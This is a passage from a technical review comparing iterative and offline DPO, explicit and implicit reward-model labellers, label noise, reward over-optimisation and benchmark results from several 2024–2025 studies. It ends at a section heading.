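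In a less artificial comparison by Swamy and colleagues, replacing the single score with a sum of token log-probabilities lowered the reward's validation likelihood on held-out summaries. Adding the reference model, which turns that sum into DPO's implicit reward, lowered it further. The three rewards ranked in the same order when used to pick the best response from a large enough pool of new ones.

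### A simple judge narrows the search over policies

Swamy and colleagues think the root cause is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy producing the route has to pick the right turn at every junction. In their account, the reward model learns a simple rule from the preference pairs, and optimisation then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches all policies.

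The step from a reward to a policy is complicated because a policy writes one token at a time. The probability of an early token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) write this out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. For the last token, the value $q^*$ that the policy has to learn is the reward itself. For any earlier token it is

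$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

where $s$ is the next token. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a first word can lead to a good ending with reward 2 or a poor one with reward 0. If the reference model writes the good ending 10% of the time, the first word's value is 0.49. If it does so half the time, the value is 1.43. The reward is the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn different values because the reference model's habits differ.

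An explicit reward model can ignore those habits, which helps when the reward depends on only a few features. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can fall to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't fall below about $d/n$. Ignoring constants, for $d = 1{,}000$ the reward model needs about one fourteenth as many pairs as DPO when $k = 10$, and about a third as many when $k = 50$.

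The proof relies on an unusual way of fitting the reward model that allows only $k$ non-zero weights. For a method that is practical to compute, the guarantee is about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is weaker than $d/n$ in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies ($n$ above roughly $d^2$), so it doesn't establish an advantage over DPO. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and ordinary training, the explicit reward model gained an advantage over DPO as Shi and colleagues cut the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

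Swamy and colleagues tested their account on tasks where generating a summary is about as easy as judging one. For two-word summaries, another round of DPO with the reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 point. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. To judge by that measure, a reward model has to encode the human summary, and a model that encodes it can output it. The extra round brought no gain in this setting.

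Both results match the predictions, but they have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the original pairs may already cover most of what the policy writes. And a reward model that hasn't memorised the human summaries is bound to measure overlap with them poorly.

Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best response almost as well as one the same size as the policy. This supports their claim that judging summaries is simple. The result is also more favourable to small labellers than Lin and colleagues' accuracy tests, though it covers only one task.

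### When an explicit reward model helps or hurts

A separate reward model does not always give the better policy. Shi and colleagues compare the methods assuming unlimited data and perfect training, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. They find that the better method depends on what each model can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
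|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Reward model and RL are at least as good | Either can be better |

When the policy is too limited but the reward model is accurate, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy available. DPO may not, because it fits preferences between paired responses instead of maximising the reward of the policy's outputs. DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is too limited, because it avoids the reward model's mistakes, which reinforcement learning passes on to the policy.

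If the policy and the reward model are too limited in the same way, the two methods tie, and *online* DPO can beat both. Online DPO here means training on fresh pairs labelled with the true preferences, whereas iterative DPO with a reward model uses that model to label its fresh pairs. If the labels follow the reward model's predicted probabilities, the loop can at most reach the best policy for that reward model, so it has the weakness in the top right of the table. It may also have the one in the bottom left, because Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fall short of reinforcement learning when the policy is too limited, even with true labels.

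### Random errors shrink preferences but don't reverse them

The damage from a wrong label depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and random noise reverses each label with probability $e$. A model that fits these labels perfectly learns the probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

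If $e$ is below one half, $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$. For example, if $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.3$, then $q = 0.66$. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so replacing $p$ with $q$ reduces the gap from 2.20 to 0.66 but doesn't change its sign.

| True preference for A | Reward gap without noise | Reward gap with 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
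| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.83 |

Labelling errors shrink large reward gaps the most. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward gap between two responses cannot exceed 0.85, however strongly people prefer one of them. At that error rate, the learner also needs more labels to establish which response people prefer, about six times as many when the preference is close.

Noise in the reward model's *training data* can do little harm. A reward model that has learned the gap of 0.66 still scores A higher, so with hard labels the loop marks A as chosen every time, even though individual noisy labels would have favoured B 34% of the time. Averaging over many judgements adds no information, but it makes better use of the existing information, which also helps answer the puzzle.

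The averaging works only if the reward model estimates the gap accurately enough. Reversing the label takes an error of 2.20 without noise but only 0.66 with noise. When 45% of labels are reversed, the gap is only 0.16, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulations at that noise level, iterative DPO ended up worse than its starting model.

### Systematic errors grow from round to round

A trained reward model's errors are systematic. It gives the same pair the same scores every time, and it tends to repeat a mistake on similar responses. Suppose it overrates answers with invented citations, and reverses 70% of the labels that people would give when comparing one of these answers with an honest one. If people prefer the honest answer with probability 0.9, the formula gives $q = 0.34$. The reward gap is now −0.66, and more labels of the same kind only make the policy more likely to learn the wrong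 order.

A good overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers contain invented citations. Then 9.5% of random pairs contain one answer with invented citations and one without. If the labeller reverses 10% of labels on all other pairs, its overall error rate is 16%.

Now suppose each round triples the odds that the policy writes such an answer.

| After round | Answers with invented citations | Pairs of one such answer and one honest answer | Labels reversed overall |
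|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 36% |
| 3 | 59% | 48% | 39% |

These invented figures show how labelling accuracy can fall from 84% to 61% without any change in the reward model, as the policy moves towards cases that the labeller gets wrong. Better coverage doesn't help, because on-policy sampling speeds up convergence to the labeller's preferences, including its mistakes. For a similar reason, Kim and colleagues advise against making the latest policy the reference model in each round.

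### The best and worst of a pool

The usual way of choosing pairs affects both kinds of error. Write each response's score as its true quality plus the reward model's error, and suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\nu$. The highest and lowest scores in a pool of $K$ responses differ on average by $c_K\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}$, where $c_K$ is 1.13 for two responses, 2.85 for 8 and 3.53 for 16. That gap divides into two parts:

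$$\text{true quality: } \frac{c_K\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}}, \qquad\qquad \text{error: } \frac{c_K\,\nu^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, the average true gap grows from 1.01 in a pool of 2 responses to 2.55 in a pool of 8. The part of the score gap due to error also grows, from 0.25 to 0.64, because the top response is often overrated and the bottom one underrated.

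Rare, large errors are worse than this. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 100 so badly that it always ranks first. The chance of including such a response is 2% for a random pair, 8% for a pool of 8, 15% for a pool of 16, and 22% for a pool of 25, the size Swamy and colleagues used. Whenever one is included, the loop marks an overrated response as chosen. If these responses have a feature in common, the policy learns to produce it.

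Error may also make up a larger share of the score gap in later rounds. That share is $\nu^2/(\tau^2+\nu^2)$, which is 20% in the example above. As training makes the policy more consistent, its responses to a prompt may become more alike in true quality while the reward model's errors stay as large. If $\tau$ falls to 0.5, half of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is error, whatever the size of the pool.

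## Experiments with a simulated annotator

Researchers often use a gold reward model in place of human annotators to find out which labels in the loop are wrong. The gold model labels the original preference pairs, and the researchers train a weaker labeller on them and then run the loop as usual. Because the gold model can easily score any response, they can check every label the loop produces and measure the policy's true quality after each round.

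"True quality" in these experiments is only the gold reward model's score. The gold model gives each answer a fixed score on a single scale, so its preferences can't be circular or change over time. It is also a neural network, often trained in the same way as the labeller, which probably makes its preferences easier to learn than a person's. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write them counts as an improvement. These experiments can show how the loop responds to labelling errors, but not how often a reward model disagrees with people or what they disagree about.

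### Swapping the labeller in the same loop

Zhang and colleagues, whose estimation bound favours explicit reward models, also compared the two kinds of labeller in training runs. They used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, with 4,700 prompts for training and 2,500 for testing. The gold reward model was built from Mistral 7B Instruct. The policy and the explicit reward model both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. The explicit one was trained on the same pairs as offline DPO, so the loop had no extra preference data. The loop ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and 8 responses per prompt.

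In the main text, the gold reward model labels the preference pairs, but the appendix says it is used only for evaluation. The main text's description fits the rest of the paper better, because the experiments with flipped labels start from known true preference probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against the starting policy and against the chosen responses in the dataset, then averaged the two. Offline DPO reached 63.3% and iterative DPO reached 72.7%. Iterative DPO scored 41.2% after its first round and 61.8% after its second, so it overtook offline DPO only in the third. Each round had only about 25 training steps, and the win rate was still climbing quickly when training stopped, so more rounds might have widened the lead.

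They then replaced the explicit reward model with the policy's implicit reward, kept the rest of the loop the same, and got a final win rate of 66.8%. By this measure, 3.5 points of the loop's 9.4-point advantage over offline DPO remain when the policy labels its own responses, and the explicit reward model adds the other 5.9. This comparison is more direct evidence than an accuracy test because it measures the labels' effect on the policy.

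The explicit reward model was also better at picking the best and worst responses from pools of 2 to 16, which is the task it performs in the loop. Its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones too, but that comparison may be unfair. The printed formula for the implicit probabilities leaves out $\beta$, which was 0.05 in these experiments. If the code also left it out, the implicit reward's margins were 20 times too large, which would exaggerate its confidence without changing its rankings.

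The gold reward model and the explicit reward model have the same form, which is one reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using a prompted language model, Mistral 7B, as the source of true preferences. An explicit reward model trained on offline pairs still agreed with it 82.4% of the time. Gemma 2B agreed 52.2% of the time when prompted to act as a judge and 68.3% after training for the task. They didn't include the implicit reward in this comparison. They also used each labeller to train a policy. Even the prompted judge, whose labels were barely better than guessing, produced a policy that beat its starting model 70.4% of the time. The explicit reward model's policy won 77.1% of the time, so win rate is evidently not very sensitive to label quality in this setting.

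### Passing the scores to offline DPO

If much of the benefit comes from the reward model, it may be possible to get some of it without sampling new responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proposed training the policy so that its implicit reward matches the explicit reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\;-\;[\,r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

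The loss is zero when the gap between the two implicit rewards equals the gap between the two explicit scores. The developer can compute all the scores once, before training begins.

Fisch and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in DPO itself. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, wherever the probability goes. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model considers equally likely, and the only preference pair marks A as chosen and B as rejected. Compare two policies, with $\beta = 0.1$:

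| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 99.9% | 0.22 |

The second policy has a lower DPO loss, although it almost never writes the response that people chose. Fisch and colleagues prove that such policies can minimize the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair. Changing $\beta$ only affects how fast training approaches them.

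Matching the scores gives the margin a definite target. It also lets the developer add pairs that nobody has labelled, such as A with C, because the reward model can score those too. Fisch and colleagues show that this gives the same solution as the usual RLHF objective if the set of pairs is varied enough. The result is still only as good as the reward model, so they also train against a family of plausible reward models and maximise the improvement under the least favourable one. They report results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and clearly better ones on biased data.

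Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O (Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization), passes on probabilities instead of scores. It trains an explicit reward model on the original pairs, uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the recorded choice was right, and mixes this with the recorded label:

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

The policy then trains on the same pairs with $q$ as a soft label, using the weighted loss described earlier for predicted probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha = 0$ training relies on the reward model alone.

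With $\alpha = 0.2$, if the reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of $\hat p = 0.9$, then $q = 0.92$ and training stops increasing the margin once it reaches 2.44. If $\hat p = 0.25$, then $q = 0.40$ and the policy learns a slight preference for the response marked as rejected. DP3O can therefore reverse a recorded preference, which is useful when the label is wrong, but only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. In the experiments, every tested value of $\alpha$ below 1 beat ordinary DPO, and probabilities from an explicit reward model worked better than those from an implicit one.

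DP3O reached an average win rate of 68.0% in 1.55 hours of training, compared with 72.7% in 2.67 hours for iterative DPO. Offline DPO took 0.92 hours. Distilling the scores with the squared loss gave a win rate of 64.6%.

Zhang and colleagues claim that DP3O matches iterative DPO, but their own table doesn't support this:

| | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting policy | 78.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
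| Win rate against the chosen responses | 47.9 | 53.2 | 61.1 |
| Gain in gold reward | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.71 |

DP3O and iterative DPO have similar win rates only against the starting policy, which is easier to beat. Against the chosen responses, iterative DPO leads by almost 8 points. With 2,500 test prompts, sampling error in each win rate is about 1 point, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain that gap. The table doesn't give the variation between training runs. DP3O recovers half of the difference in average win rate between offline and iterative DPO, and takes 42% less time than iterative DPO. That makes it a good choice for a developer with little compute, but it doesn't match iterative DPO's win rates. The paper's more modest claim that DP3O narrows the gap is accurate.

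Zhang and colleagues also combined the two ideas. When they ran the full loop with probabilities in place of hard labels, the average win rate rose from 72.7% to 74.3%.

They compared DP3O with offline DPO for larger policies trained on UltraFeedback, using AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. In percentage points, these gains are smaller than the one in the controlled experiment.

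### Training on flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated the controlled experiment after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table gives average win rates in per cent. "Robust DPO" is a variant of offline DPO that assumes 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Robust DPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
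| Score distillation | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still improves every round and finishes 5.3 points ahead of offline DPO. This fits the earlier calculation that random flips shrink reward gaps without reversing them. But DP3O, which keeps the reward model's uncertainty, is now 5.2 points ahead of iterative DPO.

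With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, while offline DPO stayed close to where it started. One round of iterative DPO lowered the gold reward by 1.21, whereas the same number of steps with no added flips had raised it by only 0.16. One possible explanation for the larger change is that the noisy reward model gave high scores to some superficial feature that the policy could learn quickly. In offline DPO, contradictory labels mostly cancel out, whereas iterative DPO applies the reward model's mistakes consistently.

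The labels are worse than the flip rates suggest, because Zhang and colleagues draw them from the gold reward model's probabilities. They estimate that about 30% of labels already go against that model's preferred response before any flipping. Flipping 30% of the labels raises the disagreement to about 42%, and flipping 45% raises it to 48%, so the labels in the last column are right only about 52% of the time. The first column is closest to ordinary human data, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another nearly as often. The collapse shows the risk of using a reward model without checking it first, and even a small validation set would have shown that this one was close to useless.

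### Spending true labels on the labeller

So far the labeller has learned only from pairs collected before the loop began. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, considered a developer who can collect some new true labels during training. D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) uses these labels mainly to keep a separate labeller up to date, rather than to train the policy directly. That labeller then labels many more pairs without needing more true labels.

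The method alternates between two phases:

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt. The labeller, normally an explicit reward model, chooses between them, and the policy takes a DPO step on the result.
2. After a fixed number of these pairs, the annotator labels a few of them, usually the ones whose scores were closest. The reward model trains on these true labels, and so does the policy.

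The reward model never trains on its own labels. In one task, Singhal and colleagues collected 2 true labels for every 32 pairs the reward model labelled, for totals of 4,000 and 64,000 over the run. They used another 1,600 true labels to prepare both models before the loop started.

Singhal and colleagues used four artificial tasks in which a program or a formula serves as the annotator. Word Collector gives a point for each of 30 particular words that appear in a short response. Unique Nouns counts the different nouns. Contrastive Distillation scores a response highly if a larger language model assigns it a high probability and a smaller one doesn't. Math Expressions penalises errors in step-by-step arithmetic. The policies had 125 million parameters in most tasks and 1.3 billion for arithmetic. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback prompts, with either GPT-4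 or a public reward model as the annotator.

Before testing its own method, the D2PO paper compared offline DPO with a loop whose reward model stayed fixed, giving both 50,000 true labels. The loop did better on all four tasks, by a wide margin on Unique Nouns (33.2 to 12) but a narrow one on Word Collector (7.8 to 6.9). The fixed reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses generally fell during training and was at some points close to 50%. Once a labeller's accuracy has fallen this far, more training on its labels gains little, but it can still have been useful overall because the policy keeps what it learned while the labels were good.

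Fresh labels were far more valuable than those collected in advance. On Word Collector, training the policy directly on 4,000 new true labels, on top of the initial 1,600, gave a score of 16.2, twice what the fixed reward model achieved with 50,000 labels collected beforehand.

D2PO again did better than direct training with the same number of true labels. It scored higher on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and reached the top score sooner on Unique Nouns, but had no clear advantage on arithmetic. The paper reports that D2PO reached a score of about 35 after 100 new labels, while direct training needed 300. It gives this result for Word Collector, but scores on that task can't exceed 30, so the figures are probably from Unique Nouns.

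D2PO's policy also takes many more training steps, which could explain its advantage. To check this, Singhal and colleagues trained the policy repeatedly on each batch of true labels:

| Passes over each batch | Pairs seen by the policy | Word Collector score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

The run in the last row made as many policy updates as D2PO, but its training failed. Mixing in older pairs didn't help either. The reward model helps by supplying different pairs, which the policy can train on for much longer than on repeats of the same few.

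The evidence from chat is weaker. With 500 new labels from GPT-4, which cost about $60 per run, D2PO raised the scores GPT-4 gave further than direct training did, but there was no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval 2. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to their annotators having different preferences from the benchmark's judge.

D2PO works with any kind of labeller, so Singhal and colleagues tried three: the usual explicit reward model, a second DPO model trained only on the true labels and used only for its implicit reward, and the policy itself. The explicit reward model and the separate DPO model did about equally well. When the policy labelled its own responses, training failed to converge on two tasks and gave poor results on Word Collector, but gave the best result on Contrastive Distillation.

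This suggests that some of the explicit reward model's 5.9-point advantage in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may come from its being separate from the policy, since the implicit reward came from the policy itself. When a policy trains on its own labels, it learns its labelling mistakes and repeats them when it labels the next batch. A separate DPO model avoids this problem, but it saves no memory compared with an explicit reward model of the same size.

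The explicit reward model seemed to adapt faster. After training on 50 new pairs from the policy's recent responses, its accuracy on similar pairs rose from 48% to 56% on Unique Nouns and from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation. The DPO model's accuracy stayed at 54% on the first task and 44% on the second. The test sets had only 250 pairs each and both labellers were close to chance, so Singhal and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary.

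### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A developer who collects new labels every round has to decide what to do with the old ones and whether to start each round from the previous round's policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used PPO rather than DPO, so the policy directly maximised the reward model's scores.

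The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most settings had eight runs with different random seeds.

In the first round, the policy over-optimised badly. Once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, the gold score dropped below zero, even though the reward model was still rewarding its responses. When the policy restarted each round and the reward model was retrained, the gold score after four rounds was still positive at the same KL divergence. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores, mostly in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained in every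 setting.

Pooling all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, particularly at moderate distances from the starting policy. By the fourth round, this meant training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, which could explain the advantage. The source of the comparisons also matters, because reward models trained on only the latest 1,000, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, also avoided the first round's collapse. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, was no better than using the latest reward model, although averaging scores worked better with larger reward models.

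Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model couldn't fix this, partly because the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to have much effect. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement but didn't catch up with a full restart.

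The finding about pooled data probably carries over to iterative DPO, because it concerns how well the reward model judges the policy's current responses. The finding about restarts is less certain to apply, because a KL divergence of 200 is extreme and DPO with the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 should stay much closer to its reference model. Dong and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they continued from the latest policy, but their reward model was probably much harder to exploit, since it had learned from far more than the 1,000 comparisons available in the first round here. Restarting seems most worthwhile when the first reward model was weak, because the policy may otherwise carry that model's mistakes into every later round.

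### Several rounds of DPO with a weak labeller

Flipping labels at random is a convenient way to simulate a bad annotator, but real mistakes tend to follow patterns. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) produced such mistakes by having a small language model supervise a larger one. They used tasks whose answers they could check directly, such as school mathematics and database queries, so they didn't need a gold reward model.

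The larger policy first trained on example answers written by the small model, so it started out with some of the small model's errors. A second version of the small model, trained as a classifier, then compared pairs of the policy's responses for several rounds of DPO. This classifier is an explicit preference model under severe response shift, because it had learned to tell correct reference answers from a small model's poor attempts but now had to choose between two attempts by a larger model.

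DPO brought little or no improvement on any of the tasks. On mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. Performance also declined over the four rounds with three DPO losses designed for noisy labels. That isn't surprising, since some of them assume that labelling errors are random.

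Part of the difficulty is choosing $\beta$. When Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier's labels with correct ones, DPO improved the policy, and a small $\beta$ worked best because it allowed large changes. With the classifier's labels, a small $\beta$ led to over-optimisation, and only a narrow range of large values improved the policy. But a large $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to the starting model, which prevents DPO from correcting undesirable behaviour that model has already learned.

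Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to correct the example answers. They split the examples in half, train a model on each half, and have each model answer the prompts it didn't train on. They use the classifier to compare each new answer with the existing one and determine whether to replace it. At most 15% of the answers are replaced per round. They then train a fresh copy of the original language model on the corrected examples. On the same mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 36.5% after the first round to 38.5% after the third, then fell to 37.9%. Replacing answers without using the classifier made the results worse, so its judgements were useful despite being unreliable.

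Like the restarts in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this prevents the policy from carrying its errors directly from one round to the next. Ye and colleagues didn't test DPO with a policy that restarted each round, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from restarting and how much from imitating chosen answers instead of widening the margin between chosen and rejected ones.

A simpler precaution when using DPO with a weak labeller is to train only on the comparisons about which the labeller is most confident. Training on all of the classifier's comparisons gave an accuracy of 32% after one round, while training on only the most confident 15% gave 36%. This is a larger difference than any of the alternative losses made, and it requires only some extra sampling.

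Ye and colleagues also ran two rounds of both methods with human annotators, using Llama 3 70B as the policy. They gave online workers one to two minutes to write each example answer and up to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better than DPO, but this time DPO also improved on the starting policy before levelling off. The results most resembled their simulations with flawed examples and reliable comparisons. Even with little time, people could apparently tell which of two answers was better, so simulating them with the small classifier may understate how well they judge answers on everyday tasks.

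## Training runs compared on chat and reasoning benchmarks

Developers rarely have a gold reward model to measure whether a chat model has improved, so they rely on public benchmarks. Most published comparisons of labellers include AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general instructions, and GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each one with an answer that GPT-4 wrote. Researchers usually report the length-controlled win rate, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical, and its original win rate is not adjusted for length.

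### A run that changes only the labeller

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Gemma 2B with offline DPO on UltraFeedback and trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO with each model as the labeller, taking the prompts and the pair-selection method from *RLHF Workflow*. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 in per cent.

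| Labeller | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Iterative DPO scored 3.8 points higher than offline DPO when the explicit reward model labelled the preferences, and 1.0 point higher when the implicit reward did. About 72% of the 3.8-point gain therefore depended on the explicit labeller. With either labeller, about nine tenths of the gain came in the first round.

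Lin and colleagues fixed both labellers before the loop began. The implicit reward always came from the policy trained with offline DPO, even in the second round, when it scored a later policy's responses. The policy being trained therefore couldn't learn its own labelling mistakes and repeat them, as it could in Singhal and colleagues' D2PO experiments when a policy labelled its own training data. This makes less accurate labels the more likely cause of the gap.

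The evidence is thin because Lin and colleagues tested one small model on one benchmark, and their table doesn't give the variation between training runs. If each of the 805 comparisons counts as an independent win or loss, the final gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both models answered the same prompts, which probably reduces that error, but a second training run could widen or narrow the gap. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size because it agrees with the accuracy tests and with Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a simulated annotator.

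### RLHF Workflow's scores

Dong and colleagues report a much larger gain for Llama 3 8B. The table includes MT-Bench scores, for which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and average accuracy on six academic tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, science and truthfulness.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | 63.5 |
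| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | 65.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 66.0 |

Iterative DPO scores 8.8 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the two runs used different data. The offline run used only Nectar, while the loop's reward model was trained on ten datasets, including many pairs on mathematics, code and safety. The result is good evidence that the whole recipe works, but we can't tell from it how much of the lead comes from the explicit reward model, the extra preference data or the fresh responses.

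Iterative DPO scores only 0.2 points higher than offline DPO on the academic tests. Nearly all of its advantage is on benchmarks where GPT-4 judges the answers.

Dong and colleagues also ran the loop with other labels. In one run, they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, the older public model with a stronger preference for long answers. In another, they kept their reward model but subtracted 0.001 from the score for each character in the response.

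| Labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on Arena-Hard | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| The same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

With UltraRM-13B as the labeller, iterative DPO did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO. Results with the two explicit reward models differed by 10.6 points, almost four times the gap between the explicit and implicit labellers in Lin and colleagues' run. This suggests that improving an explicit reward model may matter more than merely having one.

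UltraRM-13B scores only 62.4% on reasoning and 55.0% on safety in RewardBench, while the newer model scores 86.4% and 87.8%. Dong and colleagues say UltraRM-13B may favour code with many comments, which look helpful but which human evaluators find useless. Training on its labels also gave a *lower* loss, and they suspect this is because the labels were more consistent and easier to learn. This is another reason not to use the DPO loss as a measure of label quality.

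### Labelling with the implicit reward and a length correction

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best case for doing without an explicit reward model. Its method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with offline DPO and runs two more rounds, using the implicit reward as the labeller. Each round samples 16 responses per prompt.

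Chen and colleagues add two corrections. The first subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per character from the implicit reward. Dong and colleagues used a fixed penalty, while Chen and colleagues search for the $\alpha$ that makes the chosen and rejected responses about equally long on average. In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones without the penalty and 21 characters shorter with it. The search requires no training runs because it only relabels responses the policy has already generated.

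The other correction mixes in pairs from the original preference data, which normally make up half of each round's training set. This matters because DICE updates the reference model every round. The labels in round 2 come from the probability ratio between the policy after round 1 and the policy before it, so they reflect only what the model learned in round 1, when half of its pairs carried its own labels. Including the original pairs means that the round 2 labels still reflect some outside judgement.

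The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after offline DPO | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Further offline DPO | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Policy prompted to grade its own responses | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

DICE gained 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Zephyr and 9.4 with Llama 3, using about 10,000 of the preference pairs that the starting model had already been trained on. The scores are probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each method by its performance on the same benchmark.

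These gains are far larger than the one point that the implicit reward added in Lin and colleagues' run, and the ablations for Zephyr suggest a reason for the difference. All the figures are length-controlled win rates after one round, and the starting model scored 12.7.

| Length penalty | New pairs only | Half old pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Balanced | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Twice as strong | 14.4 | 14.9 |

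Without either correction, the implicit reward gained only 0.6 points, much as it did for Lin and colleagues. The length penalty alone raised the gain to 6.2 points. Lin and colleagues don't mention a length penalty, so the implicit reward's poor result in their run may have been partly due to length bias, which is easy to correct.

An explicit reward model may benefit from the same correction, as Dong and colleagues' model did. A useful experiment would train both labellers on the same pairs, balance the lengths for both, and run the loop twice. Neither group did this, so it's unclear how much of the explicit reward model's lead would remain.

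### Whether DICE had a fair explicit baseline

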